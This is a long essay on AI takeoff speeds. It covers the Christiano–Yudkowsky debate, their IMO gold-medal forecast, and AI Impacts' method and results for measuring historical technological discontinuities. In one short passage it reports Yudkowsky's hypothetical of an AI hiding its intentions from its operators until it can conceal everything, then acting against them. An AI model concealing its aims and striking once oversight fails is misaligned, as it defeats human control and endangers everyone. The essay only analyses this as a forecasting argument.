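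Reducing Suffering's *AGI continues default trends* makes a similar argument using an imaginary economy with 100 equally important parts. If one part grew tenfold overnight, the whole economy would grow by only 9%. The essay accepts that aircraft improved abruptly, but attributes this to their dependence on insights into fairly simple physics. It identifies no comparable jump in the size of the world economy or in the capabilities of computers.

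Part of Hanson's argument has held up poorly. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, as evidence that AI didn't need separate expertise for each area. He said events had gone further against Hanson than he himself had predicted, and counted this as his own mistake. But a general method can still improve smoothly, and the steady relationship between computing power and ability since then suggests that one has.

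### The starting estimate

Grace starts from the base rate for technologies in general, which doesn't depend on Christiano's economics. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* treated smooth progress as the default without defending it, then found weaknesses in each argument for a jump and returned to the default. Someone could instead assume a fast takeoff and pick holes in the arguments for a slow one. A measured base rate is a better answer to this complaint than intuition, provided that other technologies are a fair comparison. The rate is disputed, though. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* who had looked at 50 technologies found that big discontinuities were much more common than the 5% mentioned there.

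### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepted that a powerful system usually has a slightly weaker precursor, but denied that the precursor has nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was a pile of material that could almost sustain one. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He guessed that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" that humans have, but far less than 10% of humans' impact on the world.

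Smooth progress on one measure can hide a sudden change in something more important. Suppose a job has 50 steps and an AI system has to get every one right. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes about 0.5% of jobs. At 95% it finishes about 8%, and at 99% about 61%. An employer would see the system go from useless to useful, even though its accuracy per step had improved only modestly.

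Yudkowsky's example was an AI that wants to act against its operators. It has reason to wait while it can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean, and to act once it is very sure it can conceal everything. Its behavior would therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved smoothly.

He expected the same of the world economy. Growth would stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, so there would never be a four-year doubling to serve as a warning.

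Yudkowsky also objected that, whatever happens, people can look back, find a quantity that rose steadily, and declare that the outcome was not unprecedented. That doesn't help someone who has to pick the right quantity in advance. When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" The objection also applies in part to AI Impacts, which uses judgment to decide how to extrapolate past progress.

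Christiano suggested several measures: the computing power needed for a task, the quality or revenue that a fixed amount of resources produces, and, for Go, the programs' ratings. He repeatedly offered to bet. Yudkowsky mostly would not make predictions that differed from Christiano's, which weakens his claim that events kept surprising Christiano's side. Choosing a jump after the fact is no stronger evidence than choosing a smooth trend after the fact. In a further conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would falsify Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. Two weeks earlier, he had counted another result as a tiny piece of evidence for Christiano.

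In 2021 Christiano predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve steadily, and greatly speed up programming before any catastrophe. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, which fits his prediction well. But Yudkowsky had said that he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers adopted it everywhere, so this outcome does little to settle their disagreement.

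### The Olympiad forecast

They did put numbers on one question, whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the time limits and most other rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed version of the contest for machines. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which under the definition he set in advance would usually be number six.

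Yudkowsky, who had done less research for his estimate, gave a probability of "at least 16%" that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. He excluded the Grand Challenge's rule that developers must release the AI publicly beforehand, because he considered it an obstacle unrelated to ability.

Both therefore expected AI to fail. Yudkowsky gave success twice the probability that Christiano did, so he would gain one "bit" of credit if AI succeeded. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then favor Yudkowsky two to one. If AI failed, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had put the chance of failure at 92% and Yudkowsky had put it at 84%. Christiano later withdrew the suggestion that readers should reweight their trust this way, because neither man had thought about the question very carefully.

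On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level. According to his description, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei emphasized that OpenAI had not used a narrow, task-specific method. The model solved the first five of the six problems. Google also reached gold that month. Some readers doubted at first that OpenAI's announcement met the terms, but a prediction market on the question resolved to "yes", with Christiano's confirmation.

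Christiano had written beforehand that an AI gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff (a fast, abrupt one) from 30% to 50%. He would take it as evidence that engineering effort and people's decisions limit progress more than the gradual scaling of models does, and that he had been too confident in his forecasts. He planned a somewhat smaller change if AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, which seems to be what happened.

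Yet Christiano had also warned that the result would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had invested in theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. His warning is hard to reconcile with a 20-point increase in the chance of a hard takeoff, and it seems more reasonable than the increase. He also guessed that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16%. So the medal mainly shows that he underestimated AI's prospects in mathematics.

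In a comment on the terms, Yudkowsky had stressed that the Olympiad question came up only after he had listed predictions that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends, and $10 trillion being spent on training a single model. The medal counted in Yudkowsky's favor, but the economic predictions remain unresolved. When the market resolved, one commenter admitted losing track of which models of the world had led to the disagreement.

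### Where the two views part

Much of the dispute is about whether general intelligence has a core that a developer could stumble upon. Christiano answered the comparison with chimpanzees much as AI Impacts did, by pointing out that evolution never selected for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so a fairly small change must still have made many new abilities possible at once, and AI designs may allow the same. Christiano didn't believe in such a core. He thought anything that helped with general problem solving would also help with ordinary uses of AI, so developers would find it early and improve it gradually.

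They also disagreed about where a world-ending system would come from. Christiano expected it to be an ordinary example of a technology that already earned trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky thought it might come from someone spending $1 billion on an unusual area of AI where nobody had yet spent $100 million. Christiano answered that if this could happen, products worth $100 billion a year should also appear suddenly. Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought regulation and bureaucracy kept most inventions from making much money quickly. In his view, a company could have the technology for a true self-driving car and destroy the world years before anyone approved the car for sale. If he is right, revenue and economic growth could look normal until the end, so they would be poor evidence against him.

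The remaining disagreement is about self-improvement. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, at which point its impact would take about a year to double. He argued that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month and would have started first. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each round multiplies the number of neutrons by some factor. The reaction dies out if that factor is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold in 10,000 rounds if it is 1.001.

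But a reaction only just above the threshold takes almost 700 rounds to double. If each round of AI improvement took a month, doubling would take about 58 years. If each took a minute, it would take less than 12 hours. The comparison therefore can't show that a takeoff would be sudden without an estimate of how long each round takes and how far the system gets past the threshold. Christiano expected years to pass between mediocre and great self-improvement, while Yudkowsky guessed a month, or possibly an hour.

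## How a discontinuity is measured

A base rate for sudden progress depends on what researchers count as sudden. They have to compare progress with the path people expected it to take, and *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2019) describes how the project's researchers estimated that path. Several people had worked on the cases since 2015, using somewhat different methods, and in 2019 the project tried to make the whole collection consistent. It first published the description in June 2019 and last updated it in March 2021.

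### From a suggestion to a series of numbers

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. The suggestions came from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, and Google Images searches for abrupt graphs. About fifty still needed work when AI Impacts wrote its description. People mostly suggested things that looked abrupt, so jumps are heavily overrepresented in the collection.

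A suggestion such as "Eli Whitney's cotton gin" can't be measured until someone chooses a metric. A gin takes the seeds out of cotton, so a better one might raise the amount one worker cleans in a day, lower the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or change the number of injuries. It could transform one and hardly affect another. The researchers looked for metrics that people naturally care about, but their choice depended a good deal on which data they could find. They avoided metrics that would jump for a boring reason, and gave the example of the amount of seltzer delivered each week to Grace's street around the time her household discovered a cheap grocery store. They also avoided close copies of metrics already known to jump, since anyone can produce more of those.

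When the records were vague, the researchers entered cautious figures. If a source put a value between 10 and 12, they entered 10. If they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. Both choices shrink the jump at that point, but they can enlarge the next one, which then starts from a lower value or a later date.

### Drawing the past trend

For each new point in the series, the researcher decides what the earlier points would have led people to expect. AI Impacts uses a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly follow some other shape, and it generally doesn't search for a better fit. It uses a straight line when the series doesn't bend upward, and tends to use an exponential in ambiguous cases.

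The researcher also decides how far back the trend goes. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, the researcher might use only the years since 1967 to calculate the expected rate for a new point in 1992. The rate is the average between the first and last points of the chosen period, not a line of best fit through all the points. This makes the arithmetic easy to check, but the rate depends entirely on two points.

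The researchers generally wait for two fast steps in a row before they assume that progress will continue at the faster pace, and they start the new trend at the third point. They don't score a point if it has fewer than two predecessors, if its value is too ambiguous, or if they suspect that earlier records are missing.

### The formula

The size of a jump follows from four numbers:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

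In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years of progress.

Subtracting the elapsed years prevents a delay from looking like a breakthrough. If the same metric had stayed at 600 for a century and then risen to 800, it would only have caught up with its trend, and the discontinuity would be zero years.

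For an exponential trend, the researcher has to count proportional gains instead of units, which requires logarithms. If a metric grows by a fraction g each year, the first part of the formula becomes ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ ln(1 + g).

The thresholds of 10 years for a moderate discontinuity and 100 for a large one are round numbers, so a case close to either threshold can easily change category. If the metric in the example had been rising by 1.9 units a year instead of 2, the jump would have been just over 100 years and classed as large.

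### A superconductor in 1987

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* applies the method to the highest temperature at which any known material carries current without resistance. In 1986 the record reached 35 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) with the ceramic LaBaCuO4. A year later a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 K. The earlier trend was 0.41 K a year, so the jump put the record (93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1, or about 140, years ahead of that trend.

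Sources differ slightly on the temperatures. A reference that AI Impacts quotes gives about 92 K for the new material, which would make the jump 138 years. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) says the new material superconducts at over 90 K and gives the 1986 record as around 30 K. Using 90 K with the 35 K record gives 133 years, and using 93 K with a 30 K record gives 153. All of these figures are well above 100 years.

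Mercury, the first known superconductor, was found in 1911 to superconduct below 4.2 K. By 1986, the highest known superconducting temperature had risen to 35 K, a gain of 30.8 K in 75 years, or an average of 0.41 K a year.

The shape of the trend affects the size of the jump much more than a few degrees do. An exponential curve between the same two points would rise by about 2.9% a year and reduce the 1987 jump to about 34 years. The straight line is the better choice, though, because it fits the record of 16 K set in 1941. It gives 16.5 K for that year, while the exponential gives only 9.8 K.

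A third ceramic raised the record to 105 K later in 1987. AI Impacts lists this as a jump of 10 years, which matches an average rate of about 1.2 K a year from 1911 to 1987, including the large step to 93 K. At the old rate of 0.41 K a year, it would have been a jump of 29 years. If the researchers had expected the pace of the past year to continue, the extra 12 K would have been a jump of less than three months. The rule about waiting for a third point therefore determines whether this counts as a discontinuity.

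### The Great Eastern and the choice of curve

The SS Great Eastern, an enormous passenger ship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, first went to sea in the late 1850s. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts it at 22,990 tons in "builder's old measurement", a historical estimate of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width.

AI Impacts had no long series for the largest ships of every kind, so it used the Royal Navy's largest battleships instead. The largest ship in the world can't be smaller than the largest navy ship, so the record for all ships started at least as high as the navy's. It also finished at about the same place, because the world's largest ship three years before the Great Eastern's launch, the RMS Persia, was only slightly bigger than the largest navy ships. The record for all ships therefore can't have risen much more steeply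 on average, and the Great Eastern should be roughly as far ahead of that record as it was ahead of the navy's.

AI Impacts calculates that the ship's tonnage was a jump of 416 years on an exponential trend. This figure uses builder's measurement, which suits steamships poorly because their proportions were different, but using the ship's weight instead gives almost the same jump, 407 years.

The size of the navy's ships doesn't follow an exponential very well. Its growth kept speeding up in a way that looks more like a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. AI Impacts found that one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in a roughly straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. On this curve, the Great Eastern is only 11 years early in tonnage and 13 years early in weight.

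The table compares these published tonnage figures with simple recalculations. The recalculations use navy ships that AI Impacts lists: the Royal Sovereign (1,883 tons in 1701), the Hibernia (2,530 tons in 1804) and the Duke of Wellington (3,759 tons in 1852), which is taken as the last ship before the Great Eastern.

| Assumed past trend in tonnage | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Straight line since 1701 | about 1,540 years |
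| Exponential, as published by AI Impacts | 416 years |
| Exponential since 1701 | about 390 years |
| Exponential since 1804 | about 210 years |
| Hyperbola, as published by AI Impacts | 11 years |

The choice of starting year alone can halve the measured size of a discontinuity. AI Impacts describes the tonnage trend as a straight line up to 1804 and an exponential afterward. But a discontinuity of 416 years corresponds to past growth of about 0.43% a year, while tonnage grew by about 0.83% a year from 1804 to 1852. The published figure therefore seems to use an average growth rate over a period that began well before 1804, though the jump is large at either rate.

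Using the hyperbola reduces the ship from a large discontinuity to one of 11 years, which barely counts as moderate. But 11 years is nearly the largest result this curve allows for a ship launched in 1858, because the curve predicts ships of any size by 1869. A ship ten times as big would also have come out about 11 years early, so a small number on such a curve doesn't mean that the ship was unremarkable.

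The hyperbola was also a poor forecast of later ship sizes. It reached infinity in 1869, but by several measures no ship surpassed the Great Eastern for more than forty years. The exponential did badly too, since it didn't reach the Great Eastern's tonnage until about 2274. The figure "416 years early" compares the ship with that old trend and doesn't measure how much time one engineer saved everybody else.

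Nuño Sempere measured the waiting time directly in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study of the same ship. He found that no passenger ship was longer until 1899, which makes the discontinuity 41 years. This measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of "early" and doesn't require choosing a curve, but nobody can calculate it until other ships have caught up. The wait can also depend on the ship itself, since the Great Eastern's commercial failure may have put builders off trying again.

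The choice of curve affected Sempere's results when he studied the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of a straight-line trend but 27.5 years ahead of a trend that counts every halving of the travel time equally. A record-setting round-the-world flight in 1931 was 11 years ahead of the first trend and 40.5 years ahead of the second. The straight line gives the smaller jump in both cases, whereas it gave the larger one for ships. It would also eventually predict a negative travel time, which is impossible.

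### Flat trends and thin data

Jumps measured in years are enormous when the earlier trend is nearly flat, because the formula divides by a yearly rate close to zero. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), a balloon flight to 7,280 meters in 1803 was a jump of 1,693 years over the previous record for man-made objects. Pellets that scientists shot into space in 1957 were 864,000 kilometers away after one day, but that was a jump of only 35 years because record heights were rising much faster by then.

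The choice of curve also matters more when the trend is flat. Grace gives the strength of explosives relative to TNT as about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then about 4,500 for an early nuclear bomb. On an exponential trend between those rounded figures, the bomb arrived about 5,600 years early, roughly in line with AI Impacts' published estimates. On a straight line, it arrived three million years early. Neither number is worth taking literally, but both show that the jump was large.

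A jump that follows a flat trend can disappear when the metric changes. When AI Impacts later studied the greatest altitude anyone had reached, it measured from sea level and counted mountaineers. People had already climbed higher than the early balloon flights, so those flights no longer counted as jumps. The only jump of more than ten years since 1800 was Gagarin's flight, at 23 years.

Missing records are a more serious problem, because they make gradual progress look sudden. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the main page for the research, includes two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, that each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts warns that not knowing about other early gins could easily explain both. Finding a few forgotten machines in between might break the same total improvement into ordinary steps.

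Even when data are plentiful, the result can depend on how a researcher models the trend. Land speed records contain no jump of ten years or more if they are treated as one straight line. AI Impacts finds four, of between 12 and 25 years, when it divides the same records into several straight lines.

### Judging whether a jump is robust

Because of these problems, a researcher decides by eye in the last step whether each jump is robust, as there is no numerical test for this. Grace explained that she made these judgments, and that a jump has to be bigger to qualify if the earlier trend is ambiguous.

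A large jump does not always count as a robust discontinuity. The pyramid at Meidum in Egypt was more than a thousand years ahead of the trend in structure height, but Grace judged it not robust because another pyramid had far exceeded the old record shortly before, and it was unclear what anyone should have expected next. She also rejected the 26-year jump in superconductors in 1986 because the earlier trend was too uneven, but she accepted the much larger jump of 1987.

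In practice, a "robust" jump is one that stands out clearly from a linear or exponential trend. The word could easily mislead readers into thinking that a result survives any reasonable change of method, and the essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* describes the final selection in roughly that way, as keeping jumps that are particularly large and "not highly sensitive to methodology". But Grace counts the Great Eastern as both large and robust, even though she reports that fitting a hyperbola would reduce the jump to 11 or 13 years. The test is still useful, since most of the doubtful cases fail it, but it doesn't establish that the trend was either linear or exponential.

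### Redoing a calculation

The subtraction and division are mechanical, but researchers must use judgment to choose the metric, decide which records to trust, set the trend's shape and first year, recognize a new growth rate, and call a jump robust. AI Impacts' public spreadsheets show many of these decisions. In the sheets for individual technologies, each color in the growth-rate column marks a period that a researcher treated as one trend, with a single shape and starting year. Grace's verdicts on robustness are in the "Clear trend divergence?" column of a summary spreadsheet.

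To redo a case, a reader can take the last record before the jump, find the first year of its colored period, and work out the average rate between the two. The formula then gives the size of the jump. If the result matches the published one, it is useful to check whether the jump stays in the same category with a different starting year or curve.

It also helps to calculate how fast past progress would have had to be for a large jump to equal less than 100 years of it. For the 1987 superconductor, the old trend would have had to be above 0.57 K a year, about 40% faster than it was. For the Great Eastern, tonnage would have had to grow exponentially by more than 1.7% a year, twice as fast as it did after 1804. An error in one or two old records is unlikely to make that much difference, so the curve fitted to past progress is probably a better basis for disputing these cases.

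The research contains small errors. AI Impacts refers to ten jumps in the navy's tonnage in one sentence and lists eleven in the table that follows. Grace wrote that she had corrected so many mistakes that she couldn't imagine none were left. She wouldn't have been surprised if further work changed the list of large, robust events by one or two entries, but would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

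## What 38 historical trends showed

By April 2020, AI Impacts had measured 38 trends in about 21 areas, ranging from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. It found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, 20 were robust, and 14 were both.

Only ten events produced those 14, because one event can set records in several trends. The first Egyptian pyramid counts three times, since it was the tallest structure by three definitions. The Great Eastern and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic each count twice. All 88 discontinuities came from 63 events. Grace finds the number of events more interesting, because researchers can get more discontinuities out of the same event by defining several similar trends. AI Impacts tracked four overlapping records for the height of structures and two for the size of ships, and these six trends supplied about half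 of the 88.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity, and 20 (53%) had a discontinuity of some kind. In an average trend, 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities, but these accounted for about 14% of the progress. AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because it picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Grace still concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought. She had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the team later found many in places where it wasn't looking.

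Some sources give different totals. Grace (2020) mentions 37 trends at the start of her April announcement but gives statistics for 38. Her breakdown by shape also adds up to 37, so one trend was probably added late. An earlier version of the project's main page listed 68 discontinuities in 17 trends, including 37 that each represented more than a century of progress. The 2018 page on AGI relied on about five cases from an even earlier search.

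These are the ten events that Grace judged both large and robust:

| Year | Event | Metric | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| 1858 | SS Great Eastern | Ship size | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
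| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
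| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

### Nuclear weapons

In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, Grace (2015) pointed out that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, and by 1960 five million times. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, about 7,000 years ahead of an exponential trend. The jump is still more than 3,000 years if the past trend is linear, or if it excludes the early figure for gunpowder. These numbers slightly understate the change, because Fat Man's weight includes the whole bomb, while the weights for ordinary explosives include only the explosive material.

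The cost of explosive energy shows no such jump. Building one more early nuclear bomb cost about $335 million in 2014 dollars. Each bomb released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which works out to about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. The same amount of energy cost about $10,500 from TNT and about $5,600 from ammonium nitrate. Including development costs, spread over the nine bombs the United States had built by 1946, raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000 per ton.

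The evidence on cost is weak. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate date from around 1920 and exclude the rest of a conventional bomb, which may have cost more than the explosive. An early blog post, *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015), also mistakenly compared a $25 million bomb of 200 kilotons with $21 million worth of TNT, but the prices only make sense for 20 kilotons. At the 44 cents a pound that AI Impacts found for TNT, 20 kilotons would have cost about $18 million before adjusting for inflation, and 200 kilotons ten times that.

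Grace also considered why cost might improve smoothly when power doesn't. If people start a project as soon as it is worth the money, it will be only a slightly good deal at first. She decided that this didn't fit the bomb, because a few years before 1945 even physicists generally thought nuclear weapons were impossible, so nobody had rejected building one as too expensive. The similar prices may be a coincidence. The cost of using the weapons may well have dropped sharply, because one plane could carry a nuclear bomb while the same energy in ordinary bombs required a large fleet.

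AI Impacts attributes the jump in power to the large gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction. Spending is another possible cause, since the United States put roughly 1% of a year's GDP into the bomb over a few years. If the physics alone explains the jump, it seems odd that the spending came at the same time. Grace (2015) suggested that the government may have spent so much because physicists could already see how large the jump would be.

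### Crossing the Atlantic

Before 1858, a message from New York to London took about nine days on the fastest ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures how quickly people could send 140 characters, a somewhat arbitrary length. By that measure, the first telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend.

The cable was slow and soon broke. According to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), Queen Victoria's 98-word message took 16 hours to transmit, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10. One engineer tried a higher voltage and ruined the insulation after the cable had carried only 400 messages. Grace calculated that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. At the speed of Buchanan's reply, the limit would have been about 3,200 words. The 2,085-year jump would therefore vanish if the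 metric were the time needed to send a long report.

A lasting connection wasn't made until July 1866. Most of the delay came from a lack of support after the first failure. In 1865 another cable snapped after more than a thousand miles had been laid. The businessman Cyrus West Field led all five attempts, put in his own money and kept founding new companies, so Grace thought he might have made fast communication arrive years earlier. The second working cable counts as a separate jump of 1,335 years, although it used the same basic invention as the first. AI Impacts had expected this metric to be prone to jumps because it leaves out technologies that work only on land or over short distances. Telegraphs were already in use on land, so the cables were much less novel for communication as a whole.

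The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how steady progress in one technology can cause a jump in a broader record. Passenger liners had been getting gradually faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic in 1919. AI Impacts gives their average speed as 106 knots, around four times that of the fastest liner, and calculates a jump of 351 years.

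Aircraft had reached that speed gradually. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But no plane could cross until its range reached about 1,600 miles, which took sixteen years, so all the improvements in speed over that time entered the transatlantic record at once.

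The same record includes a jump of 1,465 years for Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, though Grace doesn't count it as robust. The jump is bigger than the second telegraph cable's, but it has little to do with technology. Columbus's crew had gained experience, and this time he was sailing to a place he had already found.

### Two numbers for the Eiffel Tower

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts the Eiffel Tower about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest existing freestanding structure.

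The all-time record for structure height rose only about 16% in more than 4,400 years, from 146.5 meters after the great pyramids to 169.3 meters after the Washington Monument in 1884. The 300-meter Eiffel Tower, completed in 1889, came far earlier than that rate of progress would suggest.

The record for the tallest standing structure dropped whenever the tallest church spire was lost, so builders could set new records without matching the old heights. By this measure, progress looks much faster in the centuries before 1889, which makes the Eiffel Tower less exceptional. The measure also produces some strange discontinuities. Rouen Cathedral counts as a 307-year jump in 1876, although at 151 meters it was two meters shorter than Beauvais Cathedral had been in 1569.

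Grace accepted only the 54-year jump as robust, so the tower belongs with four other moderate events: the warship HMS Warrior in 1860, the Fairey Delta 2 jet in 1956, metal pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in 2009. The 10,000-year figure is larger than any in the list of ten, which is a good reason not to rank events by the size of their jumps.

### Famous inventions without a large jump

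Penicillin is the most surprising case. American manufacturers began mass-producing it between 1942 and 1944, and reported US syphilis cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years. But AI Impacts found no discontinuity of ten years or more in cases or deaths. The largest change in cases, in 1944, equaled four years of progress, though only three years of earlier data were available for comparison. The largest change in deaths equaled five years of progress and came around 1940, two years before the country had made enough penicillin to treat ten people. The Surgeon General had launched a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, which might explain some of the early decline, but AI Impacts said it might be misunderstanding something.

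Among patients who finished their treatment, penicillin may not have had a higher cure rate than the older arsenic and bismuth treatment. A 1962 medical review put the older treatment's success rate above 90% and penicillin's early success rate at 85%, though the two figures may not be directly comparable. However, the older treatment took about a year and could be seriously toxic, so perhaps only a quarter of patients completed it. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could get a full dose. On those figures, the older treatment would cure about 23 of every 100 patients who started it, and penicillin roughly 80.

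That is an enormous improvement, but it doesn't appear in AI Impacts' numbers because nobody has long-run data on the total burden of treatment. Even on that measure, AI Impacts doubted that penicillin was a large discontinuity, since the arsenic drug Salvarsan had brought another huge improvement in 1910. Before Salvarsan, doctors used mercury, which poisoned many patients and may not have worked. The lack of a sudden drop in deaths shows that the decline was gradual across the country, but it is poor evidence that penicillin was only a small improvement.

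Eli Whitney's cotton gin has a similar reputation. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* reports that American cotton exports rose from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the end of the century. But AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the 1793 machine was only 10 to 25 years ahead in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Grace's data suggest that American cotton production was already growing just as fast before the gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

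Export totals can't settle this, because comparing totals from two dates doesn't show how fast exports were already growing at the first one. The productivity figures are not much better. Grace called them dubious, and two poorly documented earlier gins look like far bigger jumps. According to *Re-Evaluating the Cotton Gin in the Antebellum US South*, a summary of a historian's research project, very few historians have seriously studied the machine itself. The estimate of 10 to 25 years should count as a best guess.

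Telecommunications has better data, but the size of the jumps depends on which curve is fitted to past progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) measures performance as the data a system carries per second multiplied by the distance it can carry it. Compared with an exponential trend, optical fiber was a jump of 27 years. But the growth rate had been rising since 1840, and a curve that allows for this fits the data better. Against that curve, there is no jump of more than ten years.

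The 27 years also seem to come partly from gaps in the data, because the data include only the main types of system. The best copper-based system of 1975 carried 274 megabits a second over about one kilometer, while the first commercial fiber system carried 45 megabits a second over ten. Measured by speed multiplied by distance, fiber was about 1.6 times as good, or roughly five years ahead at the 11% annual growth of the time. AI Impacts added a note in 2023 that the page contains uncorrected errors, though it doesn't expect them to change the conclusion. The capacity of transatlantic cables also grew without a jump from 1956 to 2018, despite a burst of construction during the dot-com boom.

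AI Impacts was not entirely consistent here, since it kept the exponential curve for ships even though a hyperbola fit better. Using the hyperbola would have removed 17 smaller discontinuities in the size of navy ships, as well as the Great Eastern from the list of ten.

Particle accelerators progressed smoothly by all three measures that AI Impacts tried: the energy of the particles, the energy available in a collision, and the Lorentz factor, which rises as a particle gets closer to the speed of light. The eight trends in metrics close to basic physics were not especially jumpy. Grace had thought it intuitive that such metrics would be more prone to jumps, because they depend on fewer separate parts that can each improve a little.

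### Which kinds of metric jump

AI Impacts divided its metrics into technical metrics, which measure basic physical quantities such as the brightness of a light source, and product metrics, which measure things people use. It also separated features, which are desirable but not the main point, from measures of performance, which come close to what the thing is for. The size of a ship is a product feature, and the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day is a measure of product performance.

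| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a discontinuity | Total discontinuities | Large discontinuities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 (81%) | 73 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 (50%) | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 5 | 4 |

This fits Grace's guess from 2015 that progress becomes smoother as a metric gets closer to what people care about. Christiano expected smooth progress in crowded fields for much the same reason. The Atlantic crossing offers weak support. Liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing, and their speed rose in small steps. Later, when record crossings seem to have mattered less to people, planes made several larger jumps.

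The evidence is thin, though. Only six trends measured product performance, so a jump in one more of them would have raised the share with jumps from 33% to 50%. If the kind of metric made no difference, a gap as wide as the one between 13 of 16 and 2 of 6 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. This figure assumes that the trends are independent, and the four records for structure height clearly are not. AI Impacts also found no discontinuities in three metrics for overall value, including the price of books and the cost-effectiveness of explosives, but these were particularly hard to measure, so it could easily have missed some.

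Selection bias could produce the same pattern. People may be better at spotting jumps in the size of a ship than in the usefulness of a medicine. If so, the product features that reached AI Impacts would include more real jumps than the other metrics did.

### Jumps and faster growth

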